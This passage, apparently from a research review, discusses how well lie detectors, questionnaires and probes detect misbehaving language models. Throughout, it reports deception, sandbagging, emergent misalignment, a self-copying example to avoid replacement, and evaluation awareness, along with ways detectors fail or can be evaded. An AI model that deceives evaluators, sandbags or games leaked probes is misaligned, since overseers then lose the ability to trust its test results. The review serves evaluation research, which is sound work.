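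To study lies induced by a prompt, the researchers wrote 64 system prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty, then asked trivia questions that the model could answer correctly. To study lies that come from training, they made 13 versions of two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They described a hidden behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses, and trained the model on those responses with the prompt removed. One version invents academic citations about AI safety, and another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. Each version reasons openly about its behaviour before answering but denies it in the answer. The test uses direct questions about the behaviour, along with control questions in the same form about behaviours the model doesn't have.

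On the two base models, the detector had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUC of 0.93 for prompted lies. On the trained versions, these fell to 0.50 and 0.62. A different cutoff would not have helped much. If the scores in both groups are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, the highest possible balanced accuracy is 0.85 at an AUC of 0.93 and 0.59 at an AUC of 0.62.

Cooney and colleagues also tested models that had received one of the secrets, a belief about the user's gender, in a system prompt instead of through training. The detector was again close to chance, so training is not the only cause of the drop. A likely explanation is that the detector mostly measured whether the model was in the habit of lying at that moment. In the 2023 study, its output correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the probability that the model would lie again in its next answers. The models fine-tuned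 for that study lied in answer to every question, but keeping a single secret does not require a model to change its answers to the unrelated questions.

Thirteen models with seven hidden behaviours, built on two closely related base models, are a small sample of the ways a model might come to lie. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of existing models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that those models believed the opposite of what they said. Under their definition, a model that has simply learned a false answer isn't lying, so a detector that doesn't flag it may be right. This makes earlier results hard to interpret, including those from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests on which both the unrelated questions and a detector based on internal activations performed near chance in many settings.

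The best detector in the retest was a language model that read the transcripts, including the reasoning. Its balanced accuracy on the trained models was 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so the labels favoured a detector that reads reasoning. They acknowledge this bias, which is a clear case of criterion contamination.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, took the most direct approach by training models to answer the question "Did you lie?" correctly. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, such as denying a capability, deferring to a user's opinion and giving a false account of one's reasoning. They trained Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training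 but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, hardly better than asking a model without this training.

A random split of the same lies would have shown only the 0.95 figure. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't close the gap, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples. Detectors transferred between behaviours that looked similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, but one trained on factual lies failed on role-play. A battery of tests chosen using one form of misbehaviour may likewise detect that form and miss others.

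The labels were a problem here too. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. If a quarter of the labels in each group had been wrong at random, a perfect detector would have had an AUC of only 0.75 against them. Hopkins and colleagues used the revised labels but still found them hard to trust.

Simple questions may detect lies better in large models. In 2023, GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked whether it had just lied, but Hopkins and colleagues report an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 for Qwen3-235B with simple prompts. However, they had told the models to lie in some of these settings, and a model that hides something without being told to may answer differently.

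### Emergent misalignment and the choice of questions

Researchers can also induce misbehaviour in one area and look for it in another. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code and found concerning behaviour unrelated to code, which they call *emergent misalignment*. Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), gives the main figures. The trained version of GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. On a particular set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original GPT-4o.

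The criterion is unusually clean, because the researchers knew which model they had trained on insecure code and the questions don't mention code. But the 20 per cent figure applies only to those questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, with some questions producing far more of it than others. They could partly predict which questions would produce more from the model's internal activations before the narrow training, when it had read only the question.

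Suppose an evaluator tries 40 questions on a trained model and keeps the eight that draw the most misaligned answers. Those eight average 20 per cent and the other 32 average 10. The rate over all 40 is 12 per cent, so a report based on the eight would overstate it by two-thirds, even with enough samples per question to rule out chance. With few samples, the overstatement would be larger, because some questions would be among the eight by luck. Betley and colleagues also used a pre-registered set of questions, and a rate on questions fixed in advance is the right one to quote for how widespread the misbehaviour is.

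An evaluator who only wants to detect such models has a good reason to prefer the eight questions. If she asks each of them five times and the true rate is 20 per cent, the chance of seeing no misaligned answer in 40 is about 1 in 7,500. If the rate were 2 per cent, that chance would be 45 per cent. The optimism comes from assuming that the same eight questions will work on a model trained on different data. Betley and colleagues saw the effect in several models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but many fine-tuned copies of a few base models don't count as many independent systems. If the activations of an untrained model predict which questions will work, an evaluator could choose questions without using any misbehaving systems, and her choice would then add no optimism.

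### Self-reports and rated behaviour

The easiest battery to run would consist of asking a model how it behaves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this approach on 25 models from 17 developers. Earlier studies had used human personality questionnaires, which may not suit language models, so Contreras wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered each item 30 times, in fresh conversations. From the 240 items that were direct statements, Contreras kept the 100 that fit most clearly into one of five traits.

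For the criterion, each model answered 20 everyday prompts five times, which gave 2,500 responses in all. A panel of three language models rated every response, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The choice of items used only the self-reports, so it could not inflate their agreement with behaviour. The correlations across the 25 models were:

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
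|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings has a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. If half the systems in a group misbehaved and a battery correlated with the labels at 0.09, its AUC would be about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Noise in the ratings can't explain the low correlation, because the ratings were reliable enough for a perfect self-report to correlate with them at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait.

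Guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and to refuse ambiguous requests, is the trait closest to safety. People and judges agreed on it more than on any other trait, so the models do differ in it. Yet Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. With 25 models, the interval for guardedness runs from −0.49 to 0.16, so a weak positive relation between self-descriptions and ratings remains possible.

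The questionnaire had passed every internal check. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items of a scale agree with one another, was at least 0.93 for all five traits, and the same traits appeared when Contreras split the data in half or left out a developer. The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions had little to do with their behaviour. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four options instead of direct statements, the models ranked in an unrelated order.

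For responsiveness, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings from the panel of language models, but only 0.18 with people's ratings. An evaluator who used only the panel would have concluded that self-reports work. The difference remained after controlling for length and formatting. Contreras treats it as suggestive, because the p-value of 0.04 comes from one of several comparisons and a sample of 25 models is too small to rule out chance.

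These traits are matters of style, so a questionnaire about misbehaviour might be better or worse at predicting what a system does. Questions about one specific act may also predict better than questions about broad traits, especially when asked in the same conversation as the act. But an evaluator usually wants to predict what a system will do later, in conversations unrelated to her questions.

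### From questions to agents

The gap could be even wider for agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answer about a hypothetical situation is poor evidence of what an agent built on that model would do. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would instead receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, file listings and an email with a passing mention of an update. Without a list of options to choose from, it would have to notice the email, work out what it means and find a way to act.

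They divide the differences into inputs, outputs, interaction with the environment and internal processing, and say that one can safely infer actions from answers only if behaviour stays the same across all four. They call their evidence preliminary and the question empirically open. Their argument applies most strongly to short multiple-choice probes and less to staged tasks where an agent can use real tools.

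Testing agents directly still leaves open which criterion to use. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares three agent safety benchmarks, R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, on the same 18 models and finds that they rank the models differently. An evaluator who validated her ten probes against one of the three might get a good result that she would not get with the other two.

One of the three, R-Judge, also has a flaw in its scoring. Models label cases as safe or unsafe and are scored by F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe cases found. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that produced valid results. If a share $p$ of the cases are unsafe, that program's F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, so 0.690 means that about 53 per cent of the cases are unsafe. The program's AUC would be 0.5.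 An evaluator can find such flaws by scoring a constant answer on her own criterion before she collects any labels.

Petrova and Burden made their scenarios more like real use by including several turns, simulated tools and conflicting instructions. People rated 100 of the scenarios for realism, and the average was 4.1 out of 5. Plausibility scored lowest, at 3.86, partly because some scenarios are deliberate attacks. These ratings show that people find the scenarios believable, but only labels from deployment can show whether a model that does well on them also behaves well in deployment.

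### Catching models that sandbag

*Sandbagging* means deliberately giving unrepresentative answers in a test, for example by underperforming or acting more cautiously than usual. A misbehaving system that sandbags can pass any battery. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for signs of sandbagging in the pattern of responses, using the same kind of IRT model as for their short tests.

Their *person-fit* statistic measures how surprising a system's responses are for a system at its estimated trait level. If $P_j$ is the predicted probability of a score of 1 on item $j$, the log-likelihood of the responses and the statistic are

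$$\ell=\sum_j\big[x_j\ln P_j+(1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\big],\qquad l_z=\frac{\ell-E(\ell)}{SD(\ell)}$$

In an invented example, two systems at the same trait level each give the safe response to two of four requests. The model predicts a 90 per cent chance of a safe response to two of the requests and a 10 per cent chance for the other two. The first system is safe on the two likely ones and has an $l_z$ of 0.7, while the second is safe only on the two unlikely ones and has an $l_z$ of −6.0. Their totals are the same, but the second system's pattern of responses is very improbable under the model.

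Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a system prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The models then responded to 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. The instruction applied to every request, only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest (*targeted*), or only to requests with a trigger phrase (*triggered*). It was worded plainly, as a persona or as an incentive. The researchers set the cutoff so that it flagged 10 per cent of 171 genuine models. The method used no information about which runs were sandbagging or how the model normally responds.

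| Requests affected | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest type of harm | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| With trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person-fit misses most of the uniform runs because a model that is more cautious about everything gives the responses expected of a model that really is more cautious. Only its trait level changes, by a median of 1.69 on the logit scale, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective runs. The group therefore compared each model's trait level on a 40-item test with its past results, which caught 84 per cent of the uniform runs. Together the two checks caught 94 to 97 per cent of runs of every kind. An alarm from either check counts, so the combined false-alarm rate can't be lower than the 10 per cent of person-fit alone and is probably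 higher.

Little of this is inflation from choosing lucky items, because the group used all the standard requests that varied between models. When they cut the 196 requests to 100, person-fit caught 11 of 11 targeted runs and 1 of 11 uniform ones with the plain wording, almost the same as before. The uncertainty comes from the small number of runs. The exact 95 per cent interval is about 74 to 98 per cent for the targeted runs and 19 to 55 per cent for the uniform ones. If the same ten or eleven models supplied the runs for every wording, as seems likely from the counts, the true intervals are wider.

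The false-alarm rate is exactly 10 per cent only for the models used to set the cutoff. For new models of the same kind it could be about 6 to 15 per cent, and a new family that behaves unusually could trigger more alarms without sandbagging. In a post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need a fresh calibration. Even at a 10 per cent rate, if one system in 50 were sandbagging selectively, only about one in six flagged systems would be doing so.

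Comparing a system with its past results also requires results from when it wasn't sandbagging. A new system has no record, and one that has sandbagged since its first test will match its record. All the models in the study sandbagged because they were instructed to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that models that are trained to sandbag, or that vary their responses to avoid detection, may be harder to catch.

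### Evaluation awareness

A system that can recognise a test can behave differently in it without being instructed to. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list it as one reason behaviour in one situation may not carry over to another, and Cooney and colleagues call it an obstacle to strong claims about what a model believes.

Suppose a share $q$ of misbehaving systems recognise the probes and respond as well-behaved systems would. The battery can't tell these from well-behaved systems, so its AUC in use is

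$$\text{AUC}_{\text{use}} = 0.5+(1-q)(\text{AUC}-0.5)$$

A hypothetical test battery has an AUC of 0.96, a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If half of the misbehaving systems recognise the battery, its AUC drops to 0.73. Its sensitivity drops to 42.5 per cent, because the systems that recognise it are flagged only 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as well-behaved systems.

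The bootstrap, cross-validation and the permutation test can't reveal whether systems behave differently when they recognise a test, because all three reuse responses given in tests. Held-out systems won't reveal it either if their labels also come from a test. Suppose that 40 of 60 systems misbehave in ordinary use, and ten of those 40 recognise both the probes and the staged environment that supplies the labels. Investigators label those ten well-behaved, and the battery scores them as well-behaved too. If the battery also ranks the other 50 correctly, its AUC against the labels is 1, and it would be 1 again on new systems of the same kind. Measured against behaviour in ordinary use, the battery separates 30 of the 40 misbehaving systems perfectly from the 20 well-behaved ones, but the other ten no better than chance, so its AUC is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

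Selecting probes probably doesn't protect against systems recognising them as tests. Selection favours the probes that earlier misbehaving systems failed, which tend to be the ones those systems didn't recognise. A more capable system may recognise them, and then the whole battery stops detecting misbehaviour at once.

The failure can be complete, as with the models described earlier that Kane and colleagues trained to misbehave only when nobody would review the answer. Those models reacted to a cue that the researchers had planted and could remove. An evaluator who doesn't know the cue can run each probe in several settings, some with obvious signs of a test and some as close as possible to ordinary use, and see whether the score changes. A system that behaves much better when the signs are obvious deserves a closer look, whatever its total score. If the score doesn't change, either the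 system behaves the same everywhere or it recognised every version as a test, so at least some labels should come from ordinary use.

Person-fit could help when a system recognises some probes and not others, since this would resemble the triggered runs. But ten probes would provide little pattern to examine, and a system that recognised all ten would look like a good one. Petrova and Burden found that nearly all their models did well on the sandbagging scenarios. They suggest that current models may handle these scenarios well or that the scenarios need work. Models that recognised the scenarios as tests would produce the same result.

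### Leaked probes

Probes can also stop working because a system was trained on them. It can learn good responses to those prompts without recognising them as a test, and its behaviour elsewhere may not change. This can happen unintentionally when published prompts end up in training data collected from the web.

A small fixed battery is particularly easy to spoil by training on its prompts. Training on ten prompts out of 500 can change the average over the whole pool by at most 2 percentage points, but it can move a battery made of those ten from the worst possible score to the best. Anyone who trains a model can obtain all the batteries in this section, because Pacchiardi and colleagues published their 48 questions, Contreras released the 100-item questionnaire, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released their short tests.

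If the leak happens after validation, the figures in the validation report are still correct for the old systems but useless for the new ones. A leak before validation can also lead evaluators to choose a bad probe. Suppose one developer's systems have learned the good response to a probe, and investigators have labelled most of those systems well-behaved for other reasons. The probe will then appear to separate well-behaved systems from the rest, when it actually separates that developer's systems from everyone else's. Random cross-validation would not reveal the mistake, because that developer's systems would appear in every fold. Leaving out all of that developer's systems would give the evaluator a chance to notice it.

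The best check is a private twin for each probe, which tests the same behaviour in a different situation and never leaves the evaluator's control. The evaluator runs both versions on older systems, trained before the probes were public, to check that the twins are equally hard, and then runs both on the new system. Suppose the new system gives the bad response to six of ten private probes but only one of their public twins, and that it fails both versions in that one pair. Five pairs then differ, all in the same direction. If the two versions were equally hard and nothing had leaked, five differing pairs would all go the same way, in either direction, one time in 16, so the result is suspicious but not conclusive. With 20 pairs and the same rates, ten would differ, and the chance would be about 1 in 500.

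Pacchiardi and colleagues hoped that even a sophisticated liar would struggle with questions that have no right answer, since it would not know which answer looks honest. But once the detector's questions and weights are public, a developer can work out which answers it treats as honest and train a model to give them. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their models to evade the detectors, but they call doing so an important next step.
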